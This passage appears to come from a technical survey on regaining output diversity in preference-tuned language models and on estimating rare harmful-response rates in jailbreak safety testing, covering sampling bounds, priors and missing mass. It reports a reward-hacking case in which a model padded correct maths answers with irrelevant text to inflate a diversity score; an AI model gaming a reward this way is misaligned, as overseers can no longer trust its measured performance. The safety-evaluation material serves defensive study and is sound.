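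Uncertainty within a single response may be more useful. *Safety Instincts* (2025) measured per-token entropy, or how evenly a model spreads probability over next tokens, in four tuned models' responses to 1,000 jailbreak attempts. Average entropy was lower for refusals than for harmful responses in all four models. Entropy could help an evaluator decide which responses in a pool to check, but it can be measured only on responses already sampled.

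In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, Luo and Gowda (2026) sampled up to five responses per prompt and concluded that about three reveal most of the observable vulnerability, with diminishing returns after that. But a flat curve between three and five samples is weak evidence about rare responses. If a harmful response has a probability of 0.0001, going from three samples to five raises the chance of seeing one by 0.02 percentage points, so the curve would look flat even if every prompt carried this risk. Luo and Gowda also note that strong tuning makes detection a rare-event problem, in which estimates become unstable.

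### Adding a harm score

PoolDPP's usual quality term favours probable responses, which makes rare harmful ones less likely to be selected. Since embeddings alone don't identify harm, an evaluator could replace this term with a judge's harm score, which would favour sets that contain harmful responses.

Suppose a pool of 10,000 responses contains one harmful response and the rest are refusals. A perfect judge scores the harmful response 1 and each refusal 0.01. Refusals have a cosine of 0.95 with one another and 0 with the harmful response. The greedy method picks the harmful response first because it has the longest vector. The random version, drawing two responses, includes it only 17% of the time, because the pool has about 50 million pairs of refusals and their small probabilities add up. Two uniform draws would do far worse, including it 0.02% of the time.

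But the judge has already scored all 10,000 responses, so sorting them by harm score would find the same response without a determinant. The determinant is useful when the judge flags many responses and a person has time to read only a few, because it can favour different kinds of harm over repeated examples of one. This saves the person time, although the automatic judge still has to score every response.

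One PoolDPP experiment shows how much a label can help when it captures the relevant distinction. When the researchers added each maths solution's final answer to its embedding, the greedy method's sets included a correct solution 97.5% of the time, compared with 92.5% for plain draws and a limit of 98.7% for the whole pool. Harm labels are less reliable than final answers, which a program can extract almost without error, because judges of harm make mistakes.

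*INSEP* (2026) compared a keyword detector with a judge on two sets of responses to 500 harmful prompts. The two agreed on 88% of one set and 65% of the other. A manual check of the roughly 60 disagreements in the first set found the judge wrong on 37, so it mislabeled at least 7.4% of the 500 responses. Plain refusals are probably easier to label than these responses. But if a judge wrongly flagged 1% of refusals, a pool of 10,000 responses containing one harmful response and otherwise only refusals would produce about 100 false alarms. A person who read sixteen of the 101 flagged responses at random would have about a 16% chance of seeing the harmful one.

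Choosing sixteen varied responses from the 101 would improve those odds if the false alarms resembled one another, and could worsen them if the judge mostly flagged harmless but unusual responses. Either way, estimating the query risk from the harmful share of the sixteen would require correcting for how they were chosen.

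## Changing the model or the prompt to restore variety

Selection can only return responses that are already in the pool. Getting others requires changing the response distribution through the decoding settings, the prompt or the model's weights. Some of the added variety may be restored, meaning the base model gave such responses fairly often before tuning made them scarce. The rest is new, and can range from good ideas to nonsense. Diversity scores rise in both cases, so distinguishing restored variety from new variety requires comparing the responses with the base model's or reading them.

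### Raising the temperature

Suppose a model recommends a pet, answering "dog" with probability 0.999 and "axolotl" with probability 0.001 at temperature 1. With only two possible answers, a temperature of $t$ raises the odds between them to the power $1/t$. At 1.5, odds of 999 to 1 become $999^{2/3} \approx 100$ to 1, so the probability of "axolotl" is about 0.01. At 2, it is about 0.03. The probability stays below 0.5 at any temperature, because temperature never changes which answer is more likely.

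A real vocabulary also contains thousands of tokens that make no sense in a given place. Suppose 10,000 of them have a probability of one in 10 million each, or 0.001 in total, taken from the probability of "dog". At temperature 1.5 their total rises to 18%, while "axolotl" reaches only 0.8%. If every position in a 20-token reply had a similar set of nonsense tokens, raising the temperature to 1.5 would reduce the share of replies without any from 98% to 2%.

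A higher temperature doesn't undo preference tuning either. Applied to whole responses, it would make the tuned optimum proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1/t} \, e^{r/(\beta t)}$. This weakens the effect of the reward and the reference model's tendency towards coherent text equally. When Lanchantin and colleagues varied the temperature on their persona task, quality declined sharply. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) reports that higher temperatures lowered the judged quality of stories from fine-tuned models and, beyond a certain point, stopped adding variety.

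The two-answer arithmetic also applies when one answer is harmful. An evaluator who samples at temperature 1.5 may see that answer ten times as often as at temperature 1, in which case the observed frequency would overstate the query risk at temperature 1.

### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized sampling asks the model to list several answers with their probabilities, without changing the weights or decoding settings. A user or a program can then draw one answer from the list. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes the method as prompting a model to express a distribution over possible responses.

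A request for one name and a request for five names with probabilities are different prompts, so they have different response distributions. If tuning has made a model favour the most typical single answer, it will presumably favour a typical list as well, and a typical list doesn't contain the same name five times. The stated probabilities are generated text, though, and need not match how often the model gives each name when asked for one. A model that names a tenth of its personas Astrid could list Astrid at 30% or omit the name. Likewise, a model's statement that it would comply with a harmful request one time in a thousand doesn't measure query risk.

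Springer and colleagues tested a similar method, which asks for several varied stories in one context but not for their probabilities. They compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. A judge model labelled each story's location, genre, main character and five other attributes, and they measured variety as the average entropy of those labels. Asking for several stories at once gave more variety than asking for one, but the tuned models remained well below the base models. With single-story prompts, variety decreased with model size in the tuned models but increased with size in the base models. Asking for several stories removed this decrease for Llama but not for Qwen.

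The gain shows that a suitable prompt can still elicit some alternatives after tuning. A better prompt might elicit the others too, so the remaining gap doesn't mean they are out of reach.

Prompting for randomness can also produce variety of little use. *Forty Shades of Blue* tested String Seed of Thought, which puts a random string into the model's reasoning. On four open-ended tasks, the method raised Qwen3-8B's average embedding distance from 0.174 to 0.230. But the model's quality score on NoveltyBench, one of the four, fell from 4.90 to 0.46. A fall that large suggests that many answers no longer fitted the prompt or that the scorer misread them.

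### Rewarding the determinant during training

Chen and colleagues put the determinantal score into the training objective itself. Their method, Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO), which they presented at ICLR 2026, samples $k$ responses to each prompt and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{k} r(x,y_i) + \alpha \log\det L(y_1,\dots,y_k)\Big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

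where $L$ is the similarity matrix of the group and $\alpha$ sets how much diversity counts. If $\alpha = \beta$, the optimum gives each group a probability proportional to the determinant of its embeddings, with each embedding scaled to a length of $\sqrt{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}}$. This is a determinantal point process with a quality term.

A language model can't fully reach this optimum, because it draws its responses independently. With two unrelated, equally good answers and $k = 2$, the ideal process would return one of each every time. Even if training makes the two answers equally likely, the model still returns the same answer twice in half of all pairs.

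The plain gradient of this objective gives every response in a group the same diversity credit, including a near-copy of another response. Chen and colleagues therefore add the identity matrix, which prevents extreme values, and subtract the score that the group would have without the response in question. Training then changes the log-probability of response $i$ in proportion to

$$r(x,y_i) + \alpha \log \frac{\det(L + I)}{\det(L_{-i} + I)},$$

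where $L_{-i}$ is the similarity matrix of the other responses. The subtracted part doesn't depend on response $i$, so it leaves the average gradient unchanged and reduces its noise.

For the free-afternoon answers used earlier, the full group scores 6.29. Removing "Read a novel" lowers the score to 3.19, while removing just one of the baking answers lowers it to 3.96. "Read a novel" therefore receives a bonus of $\log(6.29/3.19) = 0.68$ times $\alpha$, and each baking answer receives 0.46 times $\alpha$. *Forty Shades of Blue* criticizes DQO for assigning the same reward to every answer in the group, which is true of the plain gradient but not of this version.

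Chen and colleagues prove that the logarithm lies between 0 and $\log(1+k)$. For unit embeddings the range is narrower, from $\log\frac{k+1}{k}$ for identical responses to $\log 2$ for a response unrelated to all the others. With four responses and $\alpha = 1$, an exact copy gets 0.22 and an unrelated response gets 0.69, so a reward difference of more than about half a point can outweigh any difference in diversity.

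### Tokyo, New Orleans and Budapest

The full counts from Chen and colleagues' city experiment show how far each diversity reward spread the recommendations. The reward-only model was trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each response relative to others in its group. The last column is the exponential of the counts' entropy.

| Training | Recommendations out of 100 | Effective number of cities |
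|---|---|---|
| Reward only | Tokyo 97, New York 3 | 1.1 |
| Pairwise distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37, Budapest 8, Barcelona 7 | 3.0 |
| Determinant | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19, Hanoi 7, seven others once each | 4.6 |

Even with the determinant, three cities made up 86% of the recommendations. Tokyo, a good answer, fell from 97 recommendations to 1. Diversity training spread out the probability, but it also moved most of it to different favourites. Chen and colleagues don't report what the model recommended before training, so it is unclear whether training restored Budapest as an answer or introduced it. The result also comes from a single prompt.

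### DQO on Dolly and GSM8K

The larger experiments used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on Dolly, a set of general instructions, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K. Chen and colleagues compared DQO with training on reward alone and with two other diversity methods, one that gives extra reward to unlikely responses and one that rewards entropy in the choice of each token. Quality on Dolly is a reward model's rating, and on GSM8K it is the percentage of problems solved. The best-of-ten column shows the highest score among ten responses, known as pass@10.

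| Task and training | Distinct-4 | One response | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly, reward only | 0.64 | 5.65 | 8.39 |
| Dolly, unlikelihood bonus | 0.70 | 5.86 | 8.50 |
| Dolly, entropy bonus | 0.75 | 4.71 | 7.70 |
| Dolly, DQO | 0.69 | 5.92 | 8.74 |
| GSM8K, reward only | 0.32 | 76.8 | 87.9 |
| GSM8K, entropy bonus | 0.38 | 77.0 | 92.6 |
| GSM8K, DQO | 0.42 | 76.3 | 91.2 |

On GSM8K, the model trained with DQO solved about as many problems on the first attempt as the model trained on reward alone, and 3.3 percentage points more within ten attempts. The extra variety therefore included correct solutions that the other model's samples missed. The entropy bonus solved more problems within ten attempts than DQO (92.6% against 91.2%), but did poorly on Dolly. The unlikelihood bonus produced the most varied wording on GSM8K, with a Distinct-4 of 0.86, but solved only 80.4% of problems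 within ten attempts.

These comparisons depend on the settings. The table shows DQO at $\alpha = 1$. At $\alpha = 1.5$ it matches the entropy bonus at 92.6, and at $\alpha = 5$ it reaches 93.3 without losing first-attempt accuracy. Chen and colleagues tried many values for their own method but took the other methods' settings from the original papers, so a better-tuned entropy bonus might have done better on Dolly. The Dolly ratings for one response are also noisy. The paper reports both 5.92 and 6.56 for what appears to be the same DQO setting, and this difference is larger than the gap between DQO and training on reward alone.

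DQO is meant to increase variety in meaning, but most of the diversity scores in these experiments count words. A small human study supports the claim about meaning. People compared sets of four responses from the two models on 18 prompts. A score of 0.5 meant no difference, and higher scores meant that DQO's responses were more varied. The scores averaged 0.66 and exceeded 0.5 on 17 of the prompts.

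Too much weight on diversity makes the responses much worse. Adding 0.1 times the identity matrix, rather than the full identity matrix, raised Distinct-4 on Dolly to 0.96 but lowered the rating of a single response from 6.56 to 3.44.

### A correct answer followed by something irrelevant

On GSM8K, Chen and colleagues first rewarded only a correct final answer. The model learned to solve the problem and then write random text. For example, after working out that Gretchen had 110 coins, it began a multiple-choice question about the last digits of powers of 5. The answer checker ignored the extra text, but the encoder embedded the whole response, so the irrelevant text made the group look more diverse.

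Chen and colleagues then multiplied the diversity bonus by the similarity between the prompt and the response. The model adapted by adding text on a loosely related subject. For example, after calculating the length of Bobby's lunch breaks, it made up a problem about walking Bobby's dog. The added text was new but useless. It disappeared when they used a reward model that rates the entire response, which shows that a diversity reward needs a quality check covering all the text the encoder processes.

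### Taking alternatives from the tuned model

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), by Lanchantin and colleagues, changes which preference pairs DPO trains on. It samples a pool of responses from the model, scores them with a reward model and forms a high-reward and a low-reward group. The preferred response is the most unusual one in the high group, and the rejected response is the most ordinary one in the low group. A response can count as unusual if the model gives it a low probability, if it uses rare words or if a judge model identifies it as unusual.

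On the persona task, every valid response had the same reward, so both responses in a pair came from the same group and differed mainly in how common they were. Among 10,000 generated personas, DivPO raised the share of unique names, cities and occupations by up to 30% over the starting model and 46% over online DPO. It also evened out the frequencies of the most common names, so the gain didn't come only from adding rare names.

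DivPO has had mixed results in later comparisons. In *Forty Shades of Blue*, it raised Qwen3-8B's embedding distance on open-ended prompts from 0.132 to 0.274. In *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) found that it left the number of different kinds of answer unchanged for one model and slightly reduced it for two others. They measured how unusual a response was by its average log-probability per token, which may reward odd wording more than a different idea. Both papers compared DivPO with their own methods, and they used different models and data from each other.

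DivPO also depends on variety in the pool of responses it chooses from. When Samuel and colleagues asked a tuned Qwen3-4B ten times to invent a monster for an underground world, it described a translucent child spirit every time. Choosing the most unusual response from a pool this uniform gives the model little to learn from.

### Taking alternatives from the base model

REDIPO, a method by Samuel and colleagues, takes the alternatives from the base model. For each of 5,535 open-ended prompts, it samples 16 responses from the base model and 16 from the tuned one. The tuned model rewrites the base model's responses in its own style, keeping their subject. A judge model then removes unsafe responses, and a reward model removes those that follow the instruction much worse than the tuned model's responses do on average.

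REDIPO pairs the remaining responses by similar reward score. In each pair, the response further from its nearest neighbour in the pool is the preferred one. REDIPO then runs ordinary DPO on the quarter of pairs with the largest gap in this distance. Matching the rewards stops the training from favouring a response simply for how well it is written.

The table shows the average number of kinds of answer among ten samples on NoveltyBench, then the percentage of direct harmful requests from HarmBench that produced a harmful response.

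| Version | Qwen3-4B | Olmo-3-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.8 / 41.3% | 8.2 / 55.4% | 8.8 / 52.5% |
| Tuned model | 2.6 / 4.2% | 5.6 / 10.4% | 5.2 / 22.5% |
| Tuned, then more DPO | 2.6 / 6.3% | 5.2 / 9.2% | 3.7 / 36.7% |
| Tuned, then DivPO | 2.6 / 5.0% | 5.2 / 9.2% | 5.0 / 25.0% |
| Tuned, then REDIPO | 6.0 / 2.9% | 7.4 / 8.3% | 7.4 / 19.2% |

REDIPO closed between 55% and 72% of the gap in variety between the tuned and base models. When Samuel and colleagues chose the pairs at random for Olmo, the number of kinds fell from 7.4 to 5.8, close to the tuned model's 5.6. Most of the gain therefore came from the choice of pairs rather than from the additional training data. Most measures of quality changed little, but Llama's success rate at following checkable instructions fell from 74.3% to 68.4%.

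This is closer to restoration than the other methods are, since many of the preferred answers come from the base model. But the rewrites sometimes lose the original subject. In a check of 30 rewritten responses per model, 93% of Olmo's kept at least part of it, compared with 70% of Qwen's. Qwen still gained the most variety, so some of that variety may be new rather than restored.

### Keeping the pretraining distribution

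Springer and colleagues try to prevent the loss of variety instead of repairing it. During pretraining, they insert short tags before each passage, giving its topic, location, characters and other features. In supervised fine-tuning, the model sees tags before each response but is not trained to predict them. It learns to respond to a given set of tags without learning to prefer the narrow range of tags in the fine-tuning data. At inference, it generates tags and then a response that fits them.

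For a 2.5-billion-parameter model, the entropy of story attributes was 8.56 in the ordinary base model, 6.88 after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.30 with the tags. The method avoided about 85% of the loss in entropy, with similar accuracy on GSM8K (36.4% against 35.4%). When the model skipped the tags at inference, entropy fell to 7.01. Most of the benefit also disappeared when the starting model had been pretrained without tags, so the method can't simply repair an existing model. The experiments cover supervised fine-tuning of small models and don't show whether the variety would survive preference tuning.

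Springer and colleagues ran a controlled test of narrow training data, which the Olmo 3 comparison lacked. They fine-tuned models on sets of about 200,000 stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. Fewer topics led to less varied stories with ordinary fine-tuning, but the number of topics mattered much less with tags. The test shows that narrow data can cause collapse without any preference training, although it varied the number of topics, not the number of teacher models.

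### Giving each response a role number

*Forty Shades of Blue* presents MoDA, a method that lets the user switch variety on. During training, the system prompt gives the model a role number from 1 to 6 (for example, "You are role 1") without defining the roles. The model answers the same prompt in each role, and reinforcement learning rewards each response for its distance from the nearest of the other five. Without a role number, the model gives a single standard answer.

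A response earns the diversity reward only if a reward model scores it above a threshold. The threshold is the lowest score among five responses from the starting model, plus a fixed fraction of the gap between their highest and average scores. If the scores were 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 and the fraction were one half, the threshold would be $2 + 0.5 \times (8 - 5) = 3.5$. This excludes nonsense but allows responses somewhat below the starting model's average. Without any quality reward, accuracy under the role prompts collapsed.

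With reasoning disabled, MoDA raised Qwen3-8B's embedding distance on open-ended prompts from 0.132 to 0.482, well above DivPO's 0.274. When the task was to propose a future scientific paper, the distance rose only from 0.155 to 0.176. Quality sometimes fell, as on NoveltyBench with reasoning enabled, where the distance rose from 0.258 to 0.800 but the quality score dropped from 4.90 to 3.39.

In one example, the starting model was asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, and it named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times. After training, the six roles named that book, *The Great Gatsby*, *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. Four of these have "night" in the title, and not all six often appear in such lists. The training stopped the model from repeating one book but seems to have introduced a preference for titles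 containing "night", which the embedding distance didn't prevent.

### Whether harmful behaviour returns as well

Base models gave harmful responses to 41–55% of the HarmBench requests, so a method that simply moved a tuned model back towards its base model would restore harmful behaviour along with variety. REDIPO relies on its filters to avoid this. Its harmful response rate was below the tuned model's for all three models, but the differences are small and the 95% intervals overlap. The reported rates are consistent with a test of 240 requests, in which case Qwen's fall from 4.2% to 2.9% is a drop from ten harmful responses to seven. The results are good evidence that REDIPO does not greatly increase the harmful response rate, but only weak evidence that it lowers it.

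Samuel and colleagues also compared REDIPO with DDPO, a version of DPO that gives more weight to pairs whose preferred response is unusual. They used both methods to train Qwen3-4B on prompts from DDPO's creative-writing data. DDPO produced more kinds of answer than REDIPO (6.8 against 5.9), but it raised the harmful response rate from the tuned model's 4.2% to 29.6%. REDIPO's rate with these prompts was 7.5%, also above the tuned model's, though the intervals again overlapped.

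DDPO also made the model much worse at following instructions. Its score for checkable instructions fell from 81.7% to 56.6%, which suggests that the training damaged much of what tuning had taught. The increase in harmful responses after DDPO therefore doesn't show that variety itself is dangerous. Further DPO without any diversity signal made Llama both less varied and more harmful. The harmful response rate seems to depend more on which responses are preferred in training, and how well the training preserves other behaviour, than on how much variety it produces.

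Filtering harmful responses out of the training pairs may not fully prevent harmful outputs. Pairs of safe responses to harmless prompts still train the model to prefer the less typical response, and the typical response to a harmful request is a refusal. If the model generalised that preference to harmful requests, it would refuse them less often. The small rise with creative-writing prompts would fit this explanation, but could equally be due to chance.

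*Forty Shades of Blue* warns that MoDA's varied outputs may include unsafe ones and points to the standard mode as a safeguard. An evaluator would still need to test both the standard and role-numbered prompts. Their response distributions differ, so a low harmful response rate without a role number is weak evidence of a low rate with one.

HarmBench rates are also too coarse to detect changes in rare behaviour. Suppose diversity training raised the probability of a harmful response a hundredfold, from 7 in a million to 7 in 10,000, on each of 240 requests. With one response per request, the test would still yield no harmful responses about 85% of the time.

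## What a small sample says about a rare harmful response

A safety test with one response per request measures an average over many requests and gives very little information about any one of them. To estimate the query risk $p$ of a single prompt, an evaluator has to sample that prompt repeatedly. In plain sampling, the evaluator draws $N$ independent responses, counts the number $K$ that the judge labels harmful, and estimates $p$ as $K/N$. If the judge makes no mistakes, this estimate is correct on average for any $N$, but when $p$ is small, the error in a single estimate is often larger than $p$.

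### Sampling error

The standard deviation of $K/N$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. Dividing it by $p$ gives the relative error:

$$\frac{1}{p}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}} \quad \text{for small } p.$$

A sample contains $Np$ harmful responses on average, so precision depends on how many harmful responses the evaluator sees, not on the total number of responses. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 expected harmful responses, and a relative error of 50% requires about four.

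| Query risk | Samples for 50% error | Samples for 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 36 | 900 |
| 1 in 100 | 400 | 9,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 40,000 | 1 million |
| 7 in a million | 570,000 | 14 million |

The relative error matters because, in deployment, the risk is multiplied by the number of uses. If a query has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful response, an estimate of zero is off by only 0.0001 but misses about 100 harmful responses per million uses.

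If a sample is expected to contain four harmful responses, the estimated rate has a standard error of about 50% of the true rate. The estimate misses by more than half about 20% of the time, and it is zero about 2% of the time.

Even a very large sample can leave a lot of uncertainty about a rare response. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) compares faster estimation methods on toxic stories, using 1,048,576 plain draws as the reference. The reference probability is $1.24 \times 10^{-5}$, based on only 13 toxic stories. Its relative error is about 28%, so a method whose estimate differs from it by a quarter may be just as accurate. Because plain sampling needs so many draws, researchers use importance sampling, which draws from a model that produces harmful responses more often.

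### No harmful responses in 500

Suppose an evaluator draws 500 responses and the judge finds none of them harmful. The estimate is zero, and the usual methods for computing a margin of error fail. The standard deviation formula gives zero when $K/N$ replaces $p$. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed data to measure how much the estimate varies, can only produce more samples of 500 harmless responses. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) notes that the bootstrap interval and the ordinary Student interval then both contain only zero.

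A better approach is to ask how large $p$ could be without making this result surprising. The probability of no harmful responses in $N$ draws is $(1-p)^N$. Setting it to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives a 95% upper limit:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons reporting an operation with no complications so far. For 500 harmless responses, the upper limit is 0.6%, or 6,000 harmful responses per million. For 16 refusals, the exact formula gives 17%.

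The formula also gives the number of harmless responses needed to support a safety claim. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) gives a figure of 2,995 clean samples for an upper limit below 1 in 1,000. Lowering the limit to 7 in a million would take about 428,000. A model can fail such a test even when the claim is true. If the query risk were 1 in 2,000, half the permitted level, all 2,995 responses would be harmless only 22% of the time.

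The 95% means that if evaluators repeated the whole test many times, at least 95% of their limits would be at or above the true query risk. It is not the probability that $p$ is below 0.6%, which would require a prior. The guarantee holds only if the draws are independent and the sample size is fixed in advance. At a query risk of 0.6%, a batch of 500 contains no harmful responses about 5% of the time, so an evaluator who draws ten batches, intending to report only a clean one, will get at least one about 40% of the time.

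### Exact limits for any count

The Clopper–Pearson interval extends this reasoning to samples that contain harmful responses. For a 95% interval, the upper limit is the value of $p$ at which the probability of $K$ or fewer harmful responses is 2.5%, and the lower limit is the value at which the probability of $K$ or more is 2.5%. When $K = 0$, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is $1 - 0.025^{1/N}$. This upper limit is slightly higher than the one from the rule of three because the interval splits its 5% error between the two sides.

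| Harmful responses | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 16 | 0 | 0 to 21% |
| 0 of 500 | 0 | 0 to 0.74% |
| 1 of 500 | 0.2% | 0.005% to 1.1% |
| 0 of 10,000 | 0 | 0 to 0.037% |
| 10 of 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.048% to 0.18% |

If the judge is right, one harmful response among 500 proves that the query risk is above zero, but the upper limit of the confidence interval is more than 200 times the lower limit. Angell and colleagues use 10 harmful responses in 10,000 to illustrate the noise in their reference estimates. Their footnote misprints the upper limit for that example as 0.00018, which is below the lower limit of 0.00048. The correct value is about 0.0018.

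According to *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (2025), these intervals contain the true value with at least the stated probability, whatever that value is, but they tend to be wider than necessary when it is near zero.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, applied the intervals to one prompt at two temperatures. They saw no harmful responses at 0.7 and four at 1.0. The lower limit at 0.7 was therefore zero, as it is for any sample without a harmful response. They propose instead searching for harmful responses and using the sum of their exact probabilities under the model as the lower bound. This sum can't exceed $p$ as long as the responses are distinct, so finding even one improbable example gives a bound above zero.

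### How much the prior decides

A Bayesian evaluator starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible values of $p$, and updates it with the sample. The usual prior is a Beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$, which works like having already seen $a$ harmful responses among $a + b$. After $K$ harmful responses in $N$ draws, the parameters become $a + K$ and $b + N - K$. The updated distribution gives a probability that $p$ is below 0.6%, which the exact limits don't, but if the sample has no harmful responses, that probability depends heavily on the prior.

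Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how much the choice of prior matters, using a new X-ray contrast agent that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, while a prior centred on the old agent's known risk of 0.15% gives a 95% limit of 0.11%. Even priors meant to carry no information differ. Two standard choices are the uniform prior and the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight near 0 and 1. Both put half their probability on values of $p$ above 0.5, which would be an odd assumption about a model trained to refuse.

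The theory of preference tuning suggests another kind of prior. At the tuned optimum, the log probability of a suppressed response falls in proportion to its reward disadvantage divided by $\beta$. An evaluator who doesn't know that ratio is uncertain about the order of magnitude of $p$, and so might give each power of ten the same weight. The next table applies five priors to the same 500 harmless responses. The last column is the mean of $p$ after the update, multiplied by one million.

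| Prior | 95% upper limit | Expected harmful responses per million |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform ($a = b = 1$) | 0.60% | 2,000 |
| Jeffreys ($a = b = 0.5$) | 0.38% | 1,000 |
| Equal weight per power of ten, from 1 in a million to 1 | 0.15% | 280 |
| Equal weight per power of ten, from 1 in a trillion to 1 | 0.05% | 96 |
| As if 1 in 10,000 earlier responses was harmful ($a = 1$, $b = 9{,}999$) | 0.029% | 95 |

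The limits and the expected counts both vary by a factor of about 20, although the evidence is the same. Under the last prior, the 500 new responses lower the expected count only from 100 to 95. With 10 harmful responses in 10,000, the first four priors would give an average rate of about 0.1%, and the last would give 0.055%.

Winkler and colleagues argue that evaluators should use their prior knowledge and report the whole distribution, and they warn that a deliberately cautious limit can mislead. Smith's newborn daughter was the first to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8% when the false-positive rate was set by the rule of three, but 5.3% when it was set to the average from a reasoned prior. The rule of three had overstated the false-positive rate and therefore understated her chance of having the disorder.

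For language models, it is hard to find a prior reliable enough to influence the estimate so strongly. A modest change in reward or $\beta$ can shift a rare probability by orders of magnitude, so even the obvious candidate, a predecessor's measured risk, may be a poor guide. When no harmful response has appeared, it is safer to report the count and sample size with the exact upper limit, and to present any smaller Bayesian figure with its prior.

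### 10,000 responses to 313 harmful requests

The earlier figures from Angell and colleagues covered two of their five models. The table covers all five and gives the percentage of the 313 requests that received at least one harmful response. Their judge scores harmfulness from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted a response as harmful if it scored 0.75 or higher.

| Model | One greedy response | 10,000 sampled responses |
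|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The comparison changes the decoding from greedy to temperature-1 sampling as well as increasing the number of responses, so part of the increase in the share could come from the temperature. But temperature alone can't explain the increase, because Angell and colleagues found that the share kept rising as they drew more samples from the same distribution.

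The percentages in the last column also depend on the sample size. A request with a query risk of 1 in 10,000 has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful response in 10,000 draws, while one with a risk of 1 in a million has a 1% chance. The 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B is thus roughly the share of requests whose risk is around 1 in 10,000 or higher, not the share of its responses that are harmful.

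Sample size can change which model looks safer. Angell and colleagues report that the 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples, but that this changed after 1,000 samples per request. Two hypothetical models show how this can happen. Model A has 100 requests with a query risk of 0.1%, and model B has 50 with a query risk of 2%. All their other requests have zero risk. With ten samples per request, A gives a harmful response to about one request and B to about nine. With 10,000 samples per request, the counts rise to about 100 for A and 50 for B. Yet if users sent every request equally often, B would produce ten times as many harmful responses as A on average. A ranking by the number of requests with any harmful response can therefore differ from a ranking by average risk.

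For one request chosen in advance, 10,000 harmless responses give an upper limit of 0.03% by the rule of three. Olmo-3-7B had about 257 clean requests, and a limit that holds for all of them at once must be higher. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, give a simple version, $\ln(M/0.05)/N$, for $M$ items tested together with $N$ responses each. With 313 requests, the limit is 0.087%. They warn against replacing $M$ with the number of clean items, because the sample determined which items were clean.

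Much smaller samples can show what a model usually does. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single responses with results from several random seeds, for models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. A single response matched the multi-sample result 98.7% of the time under greedy decoding and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1. The paper recommends at least three samples per prompt, which can show that refusals are unstable. However, three refusals only put an upper limit of 63% on the query risk.

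### The probability of kinds not yet seen

Instead of counting harmful responses, an evaluator can sort a sample into clusters of similar meaning and estimate how much probability lies in clusters that haven't appeared yet. Statisticians call this probability the missing mass. The Good–Turing estimate introduced earlier, which grew out of wartime work on the Enigma cipher, is

$$\widehat{M} = \frac{f_1}{N},$$

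where $f_1$ is the number of clusters that appear exactly once. In an invented sample of 500 responses with four such clusters, the estimate is $4/500 = 0.8\%$. About one draw in 125 should then belong to a new cluster.

To see why this works, take one response out of the sample and ask whether its cluster occurs among the other $N - 1$. If it doesn't, that response would have been new to them. The share of responses for which this holds is $f_1/N$. In symbols, if cluster $c$ has probability $p_c$,

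$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{f_1}{N}\right] = \sum_c p_c (1-p_c)^{N-1}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[M] = \sum_c p_c (1-p_c)^{N},$$

and the two sums differ by less than $1/N$.

An estimate based on four responses is noisy. If $f_1$ is treated as a Poisson count, its expected value could plausibly be between 1.1 and 10.2, so the expected missing mass could be between about 0.2% and 2%. No other formula can guarantee much better accuracy for every distribution. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the best achievable worst-case squared error is between $1/(4N)$ and $0.617/N$. For 500 responses, this means a typical error of 2 to 3.5 percentage points in the worst case.

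Missing mass also doesn't show how the unseen probability is divided. Colombi and colleagues point out that many extremely rare kinds can give the same total as one moderately common kind. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) use a related formula in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* to estimate how many useful prompt fragments their search has missed. The formula gives a lower bound of about $f_1(f_1-1)/(2(f_2+1))$ on the number of unseen kinds, where $f_2$ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. With $f_1 = 4$ and $f_2 = 1$, the bound is three. They stress that the result covers only what the same sampling process has yet to draw, so an estimate at temperature 0.7 doesn't carry over to temperature 1.

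### Why missing mass does not measure harm

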